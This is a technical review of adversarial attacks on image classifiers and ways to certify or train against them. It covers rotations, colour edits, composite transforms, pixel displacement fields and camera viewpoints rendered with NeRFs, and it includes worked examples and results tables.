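$$\underline{a}\,\varphi + \underline{b} \;\le\; \text{pixel}(\varphi) \;\le\; \overline{a}\,\varphi + \overline{b}$$

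To find the lower line, DeepG samples some angles and, among the lines that stay below the curve at all of them, picks the one with the smallest average gap. This line may still rise above the curve between samples, so DeepG computes an upper limit on how fast the gap can change and uses it to lower the line until it is guaranteed to stay below the curve at every angle.

Suppose the gap is 0.02 at the middle of a 1° interval and changes by at most 0.3 per degree. The gap is then at least 0.02 − 0.15 = −0.13 throughout the interval, so lowering the line by 0.13 is enough. If DeepG checks ten smaller intervals instead, it has to subtract only 0.015 from the gap at the middle of each. This is the grid-gap bound with a constant that is guaranteed to be large enough.

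A separate program called the verifier then carries the bounds through the network layer by layer and computes the smallest possible lead of the correct class over the others. DeepG uses DeepPoly as its verifier, according to *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020), which also uses the method for the opposite purpose, to prove that whole ranges of parameters fool a model.

If the lead is positive, no angle in the range can change the label. If it is negative, we can't tell whether any angle does, because the bounds let each pixel take any value between its two lines regardless of the others, and so include images that no rotation produces.

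Tighter bounds admit fewer of these impossible images. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, replace each line with two connected pieces, which follow a curve more closely. To make the pieces sound, they use branch-and-bound, which repeatedly splits the parameter range, computes an upper limit on how far the pieces could cross the curve in each part, and discards parts that can't contain the worst crossing. Their K comes from the largest possible slope of the interpolation formula in each region, not from observed slopes.

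On 50 MNIST images and a small convolutional network, the pieces made a large difference:

| Transform | Certified with straight lines | Certified with two pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, 10° | 20% | 48% |
| Shear, 0.2 | 18% | 50% |
| Scale, 1.3 | 0% | 10% |
| Shift, 0.15 | 0% | 32% |

These tests took about 17 to 29 minutes per image on average. The gain was smaller when Batten and colleagues divided the range first. DeepG had certified 54.2% of CIFAR10 images under rotations of 2° and shear of 2%. Straight-line bounds with a stronger verifier certified 65.0%, and the two-piece bounds certified 66.0%, so most of the improvement came from the verifier.

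*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) replaces the transform with a generator network that produces the changed images. Its pixel bounds on MNIST were about 40% narrower than DeepG's and took 0.2 seconds per image instead of 2. The guarantee covers the generator's images, so it applies to real rotations only to the extent that the generator reproduces them.

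### Faster certificates and their limits

Batten and colleagues argue against splitting the range into many small parts, because each part needs its own run of the verifier. Cohen and colleagues made those runs fast enough to use many parts. They prove that DeepG's best line always touches at least one sample, so their version, Super-DeepG, finds it by trying each sample instead of running an optimization program. It also replaces DeepG's step-by-step splitting with a fixed set of equal intervals, which a graphics processor can handle all at once.

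For MNIST rotations of up to 30°, split into 1° intervals, both methods certified 98 of 100 images. DeepG took 211 seconds per image and Super-DeepG took 0.40. For CIFAR10 rotations of up to 10°, both certified 65%, compared with 74% accuracy on unchanged images. DeepG took about 40 minutes and Super-DeepG took 7.6 seconds. Part of the speed-up comes from hardware, since DeepG ran on an ordinary processor.

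With 6° intervals on MNIST, Super-DeepG certified 86% of images, compared with 91% for Batten and colleagues' method. With 1° intervals, Super-DeepG certified 98%. So for a single parameter, many simple bounds worked better than a few elaborate ones.

With several parameters, the number of intervals multiplies, just as the number of grid points does. Cohen and colleagues certified MNIST shifts of up to one pixel in each direction by dividing them into 100 small squares, which took 1.34 seconds per image. Rotations of up to 30° with shifts of up to 3 pixels, at the same spacing, would need 60 × 30 × 30 = 54,000 pieces. At the same speed per piece, that would take about 12 minutes per image, and the bounds would probably be looser because three parameters vary at once. None of the certificates here covers that full set, so the accuracies under the 775-point grid are only upper bounds on worst-case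 accuracy, with no certified lower bound.

Larger images are also difficult to certify. On TinyImageNet, whose images are 64 pixels wide, Super-DeepG certified 18% of images for rotations of up to 5°, using 500 intervals per image. The network had not been trained for geometric robustness.

### Smoothing and certified training

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network by changing the classifier. The smoothed classifier takes a vote over randomly transformed copies of the input, like the voting defence that Engstrom and colleagues tested, but the random draws also support a proof. If the random angles follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the winning label has probability p, then no rotation smaller than

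$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 10° and p = 0.9, R is 12.8°. Turning the input only moves the centre of the distribution, and a small move can't take away a large majority.

The formula assumes that rotating by 5° and then by 10° gives the same image as rotating by 15°. Interpolation and cropped corners break this assumption slightly, so practical methods have to bound the extra error. The certificate is also probabilistic, because p is estimated from a finite number of draws. Making the chance of a wrong certificate very small requires drawing more copies.

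Smoothing works with large networks but takes a lot of computation. In figures Wang and colleagues collected from earlier work, a smoothing method called TSS certified 70.6% of CIFAR10 images for rotations of up to 10° and 63.6% for up to 30°, compared with 62.5% and 10.6% for DeepG. With one perturbation parameter, TSS took 17.7 seconds for an MNIST image and 20 minutes for an ImageNet image. A smoothed classifier also needs many passes through the network for each prediction, whereas DeepG leaves the classifier unchanged.

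Certified training minimizes an upper bound on the true maximum loss, rather than the highest loss an attack found, so a low value guarantees that the true maximum is also low. The bound is computed during training, so it has to be quick, and quick bounds are loose. The network therefore learns to be easy to verify as well as robust.

Cohen and colleagues tested networks trained for a fast verifier called FGV, which bounds each step of the rotation formula separately. On CIFAR10 with rotations of up to 10°, FGV split the range into 100,000 intervals and certified 63.2% of images in about a second each. The network classified 80.47% of unchanged images correctly. On a network without this training, FGV certified at most 23% of images, even with ten million intervals, while Super-DeepG certified 65% of the same images.

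Larger images remained difficult even with this training. The TinyImageNet network trained for rotations of up to 5° classified only 26.01% of unchanged images correctly, and FGV certified 13.1%. Super-DeepG certified almost the same share, 13.0%, so a more precise verifier helped little on a network that training had adapted to the faster FGV.

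## Colour and composite transforms: gradient ascent through differentiable edits

Gradient ascent needs only the transform's gradient at the current setting, which is easy to compute for most colour edits, whereas a certificate needs a bound on how much the transform can change an image over a whole range of settings. Gradient ascent did badly on rotations combined with shifts, but with several restarts it has beaten grid search on a combination of five image edits.

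### The gradient of a brightness setting

Let x′ be the changed image and x′ᵢ its pixel values. The chain rule gives the gradient for one perturbation parameter δ:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \delta} = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_i}\,\frac{\partial x'_i}{\partial \delta}$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to an edit's parameter δ is a sum over pixels, where each term is the product of two factors. The first factor is how fast the loss changes with the pixel, which comes from a backward pass through the network. The second is how fast the pixel changes with δ. A brightness edit adds δ to every pixel, so the second factor is 1 and the gradient is the sum of the pixel gradients. A contrast edit multiplies every pixel by δ, so the second factor is the pixel's original value, and bright pixels count for more.

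Suppose an image has three pixels with values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the loss gradients at these pixels are 3, −1 and −1. The brightness gradient is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so the attack brightens the image. The contrast gradient is 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the attack lowers the contrast. When an attack applies several edits in a row, the gradient for an early edit also passes back through the later ones.

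Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, use this gradient to update the strength δₖ of edit k, whose allowed range runs from aₖ to bₖ:

$$\delta_k \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[a_k,\,b_k]}\Big(\delta_k + \eta_k\,\mathrm{sign}\frac{\partial L}{\partial \delta_k}\Big), \qquad \eta_k = \frac{2.5\,(b_k - a_k)}{2T}$$

T is the number of steps. The sign keeps only the direction of the gradient, and the clipping keeps the strength in its range, as in the gradient attack on rotations. Each edit has its own step size because the edits use different units. A step of 0.1 would cross 1/6 of a contrast range from 0.7 to 1.3, but only 1/200 of a rotation range from −10° to 10°. With ten steps, the rule gives steps of 0.075 for contrast and 2.5° for rotation. The ten steps total 1.25 times the range, so the search can reach any allowed value from any start.

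Steps that are too short make the attack weaker than its stated limits allow. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) found in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* that, with some standard step sizes, pixel attacks ended well inside the limit they were supposed to test.

Fixed-length steps also make the search keep jumping back and forth across a peak. Hsiung and colleagues stop their attack as soon as the model misclassifies the image. Without early stopping, the attack's success rate fell by about 2%, presumably because later steps sometimes made the model classify the image correctly again. An attack can avoid this by keeping the worst image it has found.

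### Rounding, clipping and other breaks in the gradient

JPEG compression rounds numbers, and a tiny change to the input almost never changes the rounded result, so the gradient is almost always zero. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) measured a gradient of exactly zero through ordinary JPEG compression. The usual remedy is to replace rounding with a function that has a useful gradient. The table compares three such functions with exact rounding, each applied to 2.3.

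| Method | Result for 2.3 | Slope used |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rounding | 2 | 0 |
| Straight-through | 2 | 1 |
| Cubic: round(x) + (x − round(x))³ | 2.027 | 0.27 |
| Sine: x − sin(2πx)/2π | 2.149 | 1.31 |

The straight-through method rounds exactly on the forward pass and treats rounding as if it did nothing on the backward pass. Every pixel in *MetaCloak-JPEG*'s test had a non-zero gradient with this method. *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023) points out that the cubic formula differs from exact rounding by at most 0.125. However, the formula's slope shrinks to zero near whole numbers. *TAFIM* (2021), which trains a network to protect photographs from face manipulation, got its best results with the sine formula.

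*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) uses a smooth formula in both the forward and backward passes. This gives a correct gradient for a slightly different transform. The straight-through method computes the true loss, but its gradient doesn't match that loss. With either method, the attacker should check the final setting on the real transform.

Clipping is usually less harmful than rounding. If a brightness edit pushes a pixel past pure white, that pixel stays white and contributes nothing to the gradient, but the other pixels still contribute. Hue is harder to handle because the conversion from red, green and blue values has sudden changes in slope. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) replaces the usual cone of colours with a hexagonal pyramid, which is easier to differentiate. A lookup table that returns the nearest stored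 colour has zero gradient almost everywhere, as rounding does, and interpolating between stored colours fixes this.

### Six edits in sequence

Hsiung and colleagues combined six edits. Hue could shift to anywhere on the colour wheel, saturation and contrast could change by 30% either way, brightness by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and rotation by 10°. The sixth edit was pixel noise of up to 8/255 on CIFAR10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The attack works like this:

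1. Give every edit a random strength and put the edits in some order.
2. Apply the first edit and take ten gradient steps on its strength alone.
3. Apply the next edit to the result, search for its strength in the same way, and continue through the list.
4. Choose a new order and repeat, stopping as soon as the model misclassifies the image.

The gradient attack was also compared with a grid search on the five edits other than noise, with the edits applied in the same fixed order for both. The attack used five restarts and ten steps per edit, or 5 × 5 × 10 = 250 steps. A grid with three values per edit takes 3⁵ = 243 queries, and one with ten values takes 100,000. The gradient attack fooled the models more often than the grid did, though the narrow rotation range and the absence of shifts may have helped it.

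### A gradient for the order

Five edits can come in 120 orders and six in 720, and an order has no gradient. Hsiung and colleagues therefore replace it with a scheduling matrix Z, in which the entry zᵢⱼ is the weight of edit j at position i. Every row and every column adds up to 1. At each position, the attack applies all the edits separately and blends the results according to their weights:

$$x^{(i)} = \sum_{j} z_{ij}\, A_j\big(x^{(i-1)};\, \delta_j\big)$$

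Here Aⱼ is edit j, and x⁽⁰⁾ is the original image. The loss on the final blended image has a gradient for every weight, which updates the matrix:

$$Z \leftarrow S\Big(\exp\Big(Z + \frac{\partial L}{\partial Z}\Big)\Big)$$

S rescales the rows and columns in turn, 20 times, so that each sums to about 1 again. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assigning jobs to workers, then turns the weights into a definite order. The attack updates the order at most five times.

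Suppose there are only two edits, rotation and contrast, and all four weights in the matrix are 0.5. If the gradient is 0.4 for putting rotation first and zero for the other weights, the update raises that weight to 0.55. If the next gradient is zero, the weight falls to 0.525, so the matrix keeps only part of the change from earlier rounds.

The blended images are also outside the perturbation set, because no order of edits can produce an equal mix of a rotated picture and an unrotated one. The gradient is therefore only a rough guide to the best order, and experiments are needed to tell whether it helps.

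### What the order search added

The table shows accuracy for ResNet-50 models. "Searched" means that the attack used the scheduling matrix.

| Dataset and training | Unchanged images | Five edits, random order | Five edits, searched order | Six edits, random order | Six edits, searched order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, standard | 95.2% | 59.7% | 44.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR10, pixel noise only | 87.0% | 31.5% | 21.3% | 10.8% | 3.7% |
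| CIFAR10, composite, random order | 82.3% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 30.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR10, composite, searched order | 82.1% | 69.9% | 66.6% | 32.3% | 21.8% |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.1% | 31.2% | 20.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, pixel noise only | 62.4% | 14.0% | 9.0% | 7.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet, composite, random order | 60.0% | 43.5% | 38.9% | 18.5% | 11.8% |

In evaluation, the order search made the attack stronger, lowering the accuracy of the third CIFAR10 model under six edits from 30.0% to 18.8%. In ten repeated runs of the six-edit attack on CIFAR10, the difference was statistically significant for every model. The comparison may still favour the search, because Hsiung and colleagues mention the limit of five rounds only for the searched order. If the random-order attack tried only one order, the fair comparison would be with the worst of five random orders.

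Part of the gain may also come from putting the noise last. On ImageNet, the model trained on pixel noise was easier to fool when the noise came after another edit than before it. When the other edit was a contrast change, the attack succeeded on 58.2% of images with noise last and 48.8% with noise first. Noise added last is fitted to the final image, whereas a later edit distorts noise added earlier. A random order of six edits puts the noise last only one time in six, so always putting it last might recover much of the gain. This can't explain the gain with five edits, which include no noise.

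The order search had a much smaller effect in training. It changed accuracy by less than a point with the five edits and raised it by three points with all six, while training time rose from 16 to 28 hours on eight graphics processors. For a larger network, WideResNet-34, training time rose from 28 to 55 hours, and accuracy under the searched attack fell by 1.1 points with five edits and rose by 1.8 with six. Hsiung and colleagues used only random orders for ImageNet, where training took about three days on 64 processors.

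Hsiung and colleagues also tried training without searching for the edits' strengths or order. They made randomly edited copies of the CIFAR10 images in advance and trained on these against pixel noise alone. The best such WideResNet-34 scored 47.5% under five edits and 9.8% under six, compared with 67.8% and 20.1% for composite training with random orders. They conclude that both searches are essential. But the better model didn't search for the order either, so the result supports only the search for strengths. Worst-of-10 training might have closed some of the gap.

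Composite training made models less robust to noise than noise-only training did. On CIFAR10, accuracy under AutoAttack's pixel noise was 38.7% after composite training with random orders and 49.2% after training on noise alone. *TaFD* (2026) describes these two kinds of robustness as conflicting objectives. One is also a weak predictor of the other. Hsiung and colleagues ranked ten leading noise-trained models under AutoAttack and under their own attack, and the rankings correlated at below 0.4.

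Some newer evaluations draw edit strengths at random instead of searching for the worst case. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) samples saturation and contrast from 0.1 to 1.9 times their original level, a much wider range than Hsiung and colleagues used. Its colour tests therefore measure typical accuracy over that range, not worst-case accuracy.

### Moving every pixel

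Other attacks use thousands of perturbation parameters. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, gave every pixel its own horizontal and vertical displacement, which makes 2,048 parameters for a CIFAR10 image. Bilinear interpolation fills in the moved pixels, as it does for rotation. To keep the distortion smooth, they minimize

$$L_{\text{adv}}(x, f) + \tau \sum_{p} \sum_{q \in N(p)} \lVert f_p - f_q \rVert_2$$

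where f_p is the displacement of pixel p and N(p) is the set of its neighbours. The first term falls as the model's score for a chosen wrong class catches up with its other scores. The second penalizes neighbours that move differently, and τ sets its weight. The solver, L-BFGS, uses past gradients to estimate how the slope is changing.

Moving a pixel's source point slightly changes its brightness only if the neighbouring pixels differ. The gradient is therefore zero in flat areas and large at edges, and Xiao and colleagues found the largest displacements near them. Their attack made a standard ResNet-32 choose the target class for 99.56% of the CIFAR10 images. It succeeded on 49.19% when the same network was trained against pixel noise, compared with 21.4% for a strong pixel attack.

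These success rates can't be converted into robust accuracy, because a penalty discourages large displacements but still allows them. *Joint Adversarial Training* (2019) instead sets a maximum length for each displacement. This limit defines a perturbation set, and the attack can return to it by shortening any displacement that is too long.

### Changing every colour

Laidlaw and Feizi's attack, ReColorAdv, recolours an image with a single function, so all pixels of one colour change to the same new colour. The function is a table of new colours at regularly spaced points in colour space. For a colour between these points, the attack interpolates among the eight surrounding entries. In RGB, the table has 25 × 25 × 25 points with three numbers each, or 46,875 parameters. In CIELUV, a colour space where distances roughly match perceived differences, the table has 49,152 parameters.

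The attack clips each entry to stay close to its original colour and penalizes neighbouring entries that change differently. It then returns the result of the most successful step rather than the last one. With 300 steps in CIELUV, it lowered a standard CIFAR10 model's accuracy from 92.2% to 3.0%.

Laidlaw and Feizi also combined the colour attack with displacement fields and pixel noise, searching over all the parameters at once. They trained models with 100 steps per attack and tested them with 100 and 300 steps. The table shows each model's results against the attack used in its training.

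| Attack in training and testing | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 50.2% | 45.8% |
| Displacement | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Pixel noise | 32.2% | 30.6% |
| Colour and noise | 14.9% | 5.2% |
| All three | 8.8% | 3.6% |

With the longer search, the models trained on one attack lost at most a seventh of their measured accuracy, while the two trained on combinations that include noise lost more than half. Laidlaw and Feizi suggest that combined attacks need more steps because they have more parameters. The models trained on combinations may also have adapted to the 100-step search.

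Short steps could be another reason. The solver moves each parameter by about 0.001 per step, and the limit in RGB coordinates is 0.1, so 100 steps are barely enough to reach it. On the standard model, the RGB version of the attack reduced accuracy to 8.2% after 100 steps and 5.9% after 300.

### Does gradient ascent improve with more parameters?

Engstrom and colleagues suspected that gradient ascent gets stuck on rotations and shifts partly because it has only three parameters to vary. A simple calculation supports this. A flat point is a local peak only if the loss curves downwards in every direction. If the loss were equally likely to curve up or down in each direction, independently of the others, a flat point would be a peak one time in 8 with three parameters and about one time in 1,000 with ten. Real directions aren't independent, so these figures are only a rough guide.

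The high success rates of displacement fields and colour maps fit this argument but don't establish it. Adding parameters usually also enlarges the perturbation set, which then contains more failures to find. Godfrey and colleagues separated the two effects for pixel noise. They let gradient ascent change only d of an image's n pixel values, chosen at random, each by at most ε. The success rate depended almost entirely on the product ε × d/n, so changing a tenth of the values by up to 10/255 worked about as well as changing all of them by up to 1/255.

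The same rule holds for a linear classifier. Its score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so changing twice as many values moves the score about twice as far. A linear score has no poor local maxima, so changing more values can by itself explain why the attack improves.

Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019) provide a more direct comparison in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*. They attacked a classifier that labelled faces as male or female, using generator networks to change attributes of face photographs, such as glasses or apparent age. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on 500 images, with ranges where they tested several sets of attributes.

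| Attributes | Generator | Gradient search | Worst-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fader Network | 14–52% | 89–96% |
| 3 | One Fader Network | 1–3% | 81–89% |
| 3 | Three Fader Networks in sequence | 18–20% | 56–93% |
| 5 | AttGAN | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| 6 | AttGAN | 39.4% | 40.4% |

Gradient search won easily with a single attribute, where there were only two possible directions, and lost badly with five. The number of parameters therefore can't be the main factor in whether gradients work. The generator probably matters more, since the order reversed when Joshi and colleagues switched from Fader Networks to AttGAN.

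The last two rows are the best evidence for the hypothesis. With five attributes, random draws fooled the classifier on about two thirds of the images, but gradient search did so on only about 30%. Adding eyebrow shape as a sixth attribute raised the gradient search figure to about 60%. The extra direction may have helped the search escape low local maxima, or changing the eyebrows may have been an easy way to fool the classifier.

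Hsiung and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. They compared their search, which adjusts one strength at a time, with a search that adjusts them all together. The table gives each attack's success rate on correctly classified CIFAR10 images when the order of the transforms was also chosen by search.

| Training | Five edits, one at a time | Five edits, together | Six edits, one at a time | Six edits, together |
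|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 53.6% | 30.9% | 100.0% | 91.5% |
| Pixel noise only | 75.5% | 46.3% | 95.8% | 72.0% |
| Composite, random order | 19.8% | 9.0% | 77.1% | 56.2% |

Both searches cover the same perturbation set, so its size can't explain the difference. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that more variables make the search harder. The joint search may also have used less computation, if it took ten steps in total rather than ten for each edit.

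Laidlaw and Feizi also tested a version of ReColorAdv that changes each colour channel separately, which needs only 75 to 80 parameters if the table keeps its resolution. After 100 steps, this version reduced the standard model's accuracy to 8.4% in CIELUV and 9.3% in RGB, while the full table reduced it to 4.4% and 8.2%. The full table has hundreds of times more parameters but lowered accuracy by at most four more points, and it can also produce colour changes that the smaller version can't.

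Searching over many parameters isn't necessarily easy either. *Fast Geometrically-Perturbed Adversarial Faces* (2018) describes the loss over displacement fields as highly non-convex and the search as computationally expensive. In *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021), displacement attacks mostly rearranged pixels within small regions and did not rotate or shift the whole image, so a model's resistance to them doesn't show that gradient ascent would have found its worst rotation.

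A fairer test would compare many restarts on the same image with one, three and six edit strengths free to vary. If more parameters help the search escape poor local maxima, a growing share of the restarts should end near the highest loss any method can find in that perturbation set. Mądry and colleagues' runs on pixel noise ended at nearly equal losses.

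## Camera viewpoints: searching for a distribution of failures

Moving a camera around an object brings new surfaces into view, so the new image can't be computed from the original photograph alone. The transform has to be a renderer, a program that draws a three-dimensional object as seen from a given position. The perturbation still has only a few parameters, usually three angles and three distances. But each query now requires rendering an image, and the renderer may have no usable gradient.

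### Random poses and two kinds of gradient

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, rendered 30 detailed 3D models, mostly of vehicles. Their attack could turn an object to any orientation and place it anywhere in the camera's view, near or far. Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, labelled 83% of ordinary views correctly, but for the median object it was right on only 3.09% of random poses. Some of these poses would be hard for anyone, since a distant bus covers only a few pixels. But even when the classifier got a pose right, changing the pitch by about 8° was typically enough to cause an error.

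When failures are this common, finding one is trivial, so Alcorn and colleagues tried to make the classifier give a particular wrong label. For each object, they targeted the 50 wrong labels that random poses had produced most often. Each search began with 300 random poses and then ran for 100 steps.

| Search | Median share of trials that reached the target | New renders per step |
|---|---|---|
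| Random poses | 78% | 1 |
| Finite differences | 92% | 18 |
| Differentiable renderer | 32% | 1, plus a backward pass |

Finite differences estimate a gradient by shifting each parameter slightly up and down and comparing the two losses. Alcorn and colleagues described each angle by its sine and cosine, which gave nine parameters, so each step took 18 renders. Over 100 steps, this search used 1,800 renders after initialization, while random search used 100. If random poses reach the target at a constant rate, about 670 of them, including the first 300, would have raised random search's success rate from 78% to 92%. This rough calculation suggests that finite differences did better because they used more renders.

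The differentiable renderer replaces an abrupt step in ordinary rendering with a smooth one, so that a backward pass can compute a gradient. Alcorn and colleagues found these gradients surprisingly noisy. They also warn that the 32% isn't directly comparable, because the two renderers used different lighting and divided the objects' surfaces into triangles differently.

Training on the failures helped mainly with the objects used in training. Alcorn and colleagues added 1,300 misclassified renders of each of the 30 objects to ImageNet and trained AlexNet, an early image classifier, on the result. The error rate fell from 99.67% to 6.7% on random poses of those objects, but only from 99.81% to 89.2% on seven new objects from the same classes.

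The setup made memorizing easy. The renders had their own labels and a plain grey background, so the network could have used the background to recognise a render and then only had to tell 30 objects apart. Alcorn and colleagues also collected the renders in advance, so no inner solver searched for new failures as the network changed. They expected more objects to help, but no large public collection of realistic 3D models existed at the time.

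### Six camera parameters and a neural renderer

*ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) replaced the 3D model with a neural radiance field (NeRF), a small network trained on about 100 photographs of one object from known camera positions. Given a point in space and a viewing direction, the network outputs a colour and a density. To draw a pixel, the renderer evaluates the network at many points along the line of sight through that pixel and adds up the colours, giving less weight to points behind dense material.

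The attack rotates and shifts the camera. Yaw can take any value, pitch can vary by 30° either way, and roll can range from 20° to 160°. Most objects look natural at a roll of about 65°. The camera starts 4 units from the centre of the scene and can shift by up to 1 unit along one axis and half a unit along the other two. Dong and colleagues chose limits that should keep the object recognisable to people.

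A single bad viewpoint in the renderer may be harmless in reality, because nobody can place a real camera at an exact angle and a NeRF never copies its object perfectly. ViewFool therefore searches for a probability distribution p over viewpoints, most of which should fool the model:

$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{v \sim p}\big[L(\theta, R(v), y)\big] + \lambda\, H(p)$$

Here v is a viewpoint and R(v) is the image rendered from it. The entropy H(p) measures how spread out the distribution is, and λ sets the weight of this term. Without the entropy term, the best distribution would put all its probability on the worst viewpoint, because an average can't exceed the maximum.

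If p could have any shape, its best density would be proportional to e^(L/λ). With λ = 1, a viewpoint with a loss of 3 would be about 7.4 times as likely as one with a loss of 1. A λ near zero gives the worst case and a very large λ gives a uniform average, so λ sets the balance between the two, much as q does in the q-norm of Rice and colleagues.

Searching for a distribution favours broad failures over narrow ones. In the invented rotation example, the high peak had a loss of 2.5 and the low peak had a loss of 0.6. If the loss stays at 0.1 outside the limits, the average loss under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10° is 0.44 when the distribution is centred on the high peak and 0.43 when it is centred on the low one. The search would hardly distinguish the two peaks, although the classifier is never wrong on the low one. Favouring broad failures makes sense for finding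 those that would also occur with an unsteady camera, but it can hide a narrow failure.

### Natural evolution strategies

ViewFool optimizes 12 numbers, the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution for each of the six parameters. A smooth S-shaped function maps each draw into the allowed range. The NeRF is differentiable, but computing a gradient through a 400-by-400 image would take more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory. Dong and colleagues therefore use natural evolution strategies (NES), which estimate the gradient from sampled losses alone.

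For one parameter with mean μ and standard deviation σ, each draw is μ + σε, where ε comes from a standard normal distribution. The changes that raise the average loss are proportional to

$$\Delta\mu = \mathbb{E}\big[L\,\sigma\varepsilon\big], \qquad \Delta\sigma = \mathbb{E}\Big[L\,\frac{\sigma(\varepsilon^2-1)}{2}\Big]$$

Suppose the mean is 10° and the standard deviation is 5°, and four draws give these losses:

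| Angle drawn | 3° | 9° | 11° | 17° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the mean | −7° | −1° | 1° | 7° |
| Loss | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

Multiplying each loss by its distance from the mean and averaging gives 3.2, so with a step size of 1 the mean moves to 13.2°. The standard deviation grows to 5.48°, because the two outer draws have a higher average loss than the two inner ones. The next four draws come from this new distribution.

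NES follows the gradient of the average loss over a distribution of viewpoints, so it is less likely than ordinary gradient ascent to get stuck on a small bump or a flat patch. CMA-ES works similarly.

The entropy term in ViewFool has a larger effective weight than λ. Dong and colleagues use the natural gradient for the loss, which multiplies the loss part of the update for σ by σ²/2, but they don't rescale the entropy part. When σ is 0.1, measured before the squeezing function, the loss part shrinks by a factor of 200, so their setting of λ = 0.01 has the effect of λ = 2. This may be why such a small weight widened the distributions so much.

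### What ViewFool found

Dong and colleagues ran their main tests on 100 synthetic objects so that they could compare each NeRF image with a render of the original 3D model. The table gives error rates for ResNet-50, which classified 80.72% of ordinary views correctly.

| Viewpoints | Draws from the distribution | Centre of the distribution, NeRF | Centre of the distribution, original model |
|---|---|---|---|
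| Random | 53.98% | – | – |
| ViewFool, no entropy term | 92.01% | 96% | 87% |
| ViewFool, λ = 0.01 | 88.79% | 98% | 91% |

The entropy term raised the average standard deviation of yaw from 4.6° to 21.6°. The wider distributions included more harmless viewpoints, but their centres transferred slightly better to the original models, at 91% compared with 87%, a difference of only four objects out of 100.

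The first row, which Dong and colleagues call random search, gives the average error over random viewpoints, not the error at the worst one. If half the viewpoints of an object fool the model, ten random draws will include at least one of them 99.9% of the time. So keeping the worst of ten random viewpoints would probably also have found a failure for most objects. ViewFool's advantage is finding regions where nearly every viewpoint fools the model.

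Those regions also exist around real objects. Dong and colleagues photographed eight objects with a phone, fitted a NeRF to each, ran the attack, and then filmed each object from around the predicted viewpoint. ResNet-50 misclassified 81% to 100% of the video frames for seven of the objects. It misclassified none for the eighth, an orange, which looks much the same from every side. Alcorn and colleagues had similarly found error rates of only 4% to 5% on three soccer balls.

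The search used 50 draws in each of 100 steps, or 5,000 renders per object. It took about 4.5 hours on one GPU, after about 6.5 hours of fitting the NeRF. The search is too slow to repeat for every object on every pass through the training data.

### Covering several peaks with a mixture

*Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduces VIAT, a training method built around this kind of search. The inner maximization finds a distribution of bad viewpoints for each object, and the outer minimization lowers the average loss over those distributions.

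They found that a single normal distribution, or Gaussian, was too simple because the loss has several separate peaks. Suppose a model fails on an object at yaw angles within 20° of −90° or +90° and is right everywhere else. A Gaussian centred on one of these regions with a standard deviation of 10° puts 95% of its draws there and almost none in the other. A Gaussian centred midway between them puts at most about 22% of its draws in the two regions combined. The search therefore settles on one region, and training corrects the failures there but not in the other.

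VIAT's attack, GMVFool, uses a weighted mixture of K Gaussians:

$$p(u) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \omega_k\, \mathcal{N}\big(u;\, \mu_k, \sigma_k^2\big)$$

Here u is the viewpoint before the squeezing function, and the weights ω add up to 1. Each draw picks a Gaussian according to the weights and then a viewpoint from that Gaussian. The NES update changes the weight, means and standard deviations of each Gaussian using the draws that came from it. In the example, 95% of the draws from two Gaussians can hit a failure, split evenly between the two regions. If an object has fewer peaks than Gaussians, some of the Gaussians overlap or lose their weight.

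Ruan and colleagues measured the wider coverage by entropy. For ResNet-50, entropy rose from −10.14 with ViewFool to −0.69 with five Gaussians, while the error rate on the drawn viewpoints barely changed, from 91.50% to 91.56%. Covering more peaks can't explain all of the increase in entropy, because five Gaussians no wider than the original could add at most ln 5, or about 1.6. The individual Gaussians must also have become much wider, unless Ruan and colleagues calculated the two entropies differently.

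### Making the search affordable in training

Ruan and colleagues built 1,000 synthetic objects in 100 ImageNet classes, with nine objects per class for training and one for testing. VIAT then works like this:

1. At the start, search for a mixture of 15 Gaussians for every training object, using 50 steps with 100 draws each.
2. On each later pass through the data, choose one object at random from each class and run ten more steps from its current mixture. Leave the other mixtures unchanged.
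3. For each object in a batch, draw a viewpoint from its own mixture or, half the time, from the mixture of another object in the same class.
4. Render the objects from these viewpoints, add ordinary photographs at a ratio of 32 to 1, and update the weights.

The first search takes 5,000 renders for each of the 900 training objects, or 4.5 million. Each later pass takes 100,000. Over 60 passes, the searches take about 10.4 million renders, whereas a full search on every pass would take 270 million.

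These savings leave the mixtures outdated. The search refreshes each object's mixture only about once every nine passes, so most of the training viewpoints were chosen to maximize the loss of an earlier version of the model and are not the exact maximizers that Danskin's theorem requires. Ruan and colleagues argue that the mixtures are broad enough to stay useful for a long time.

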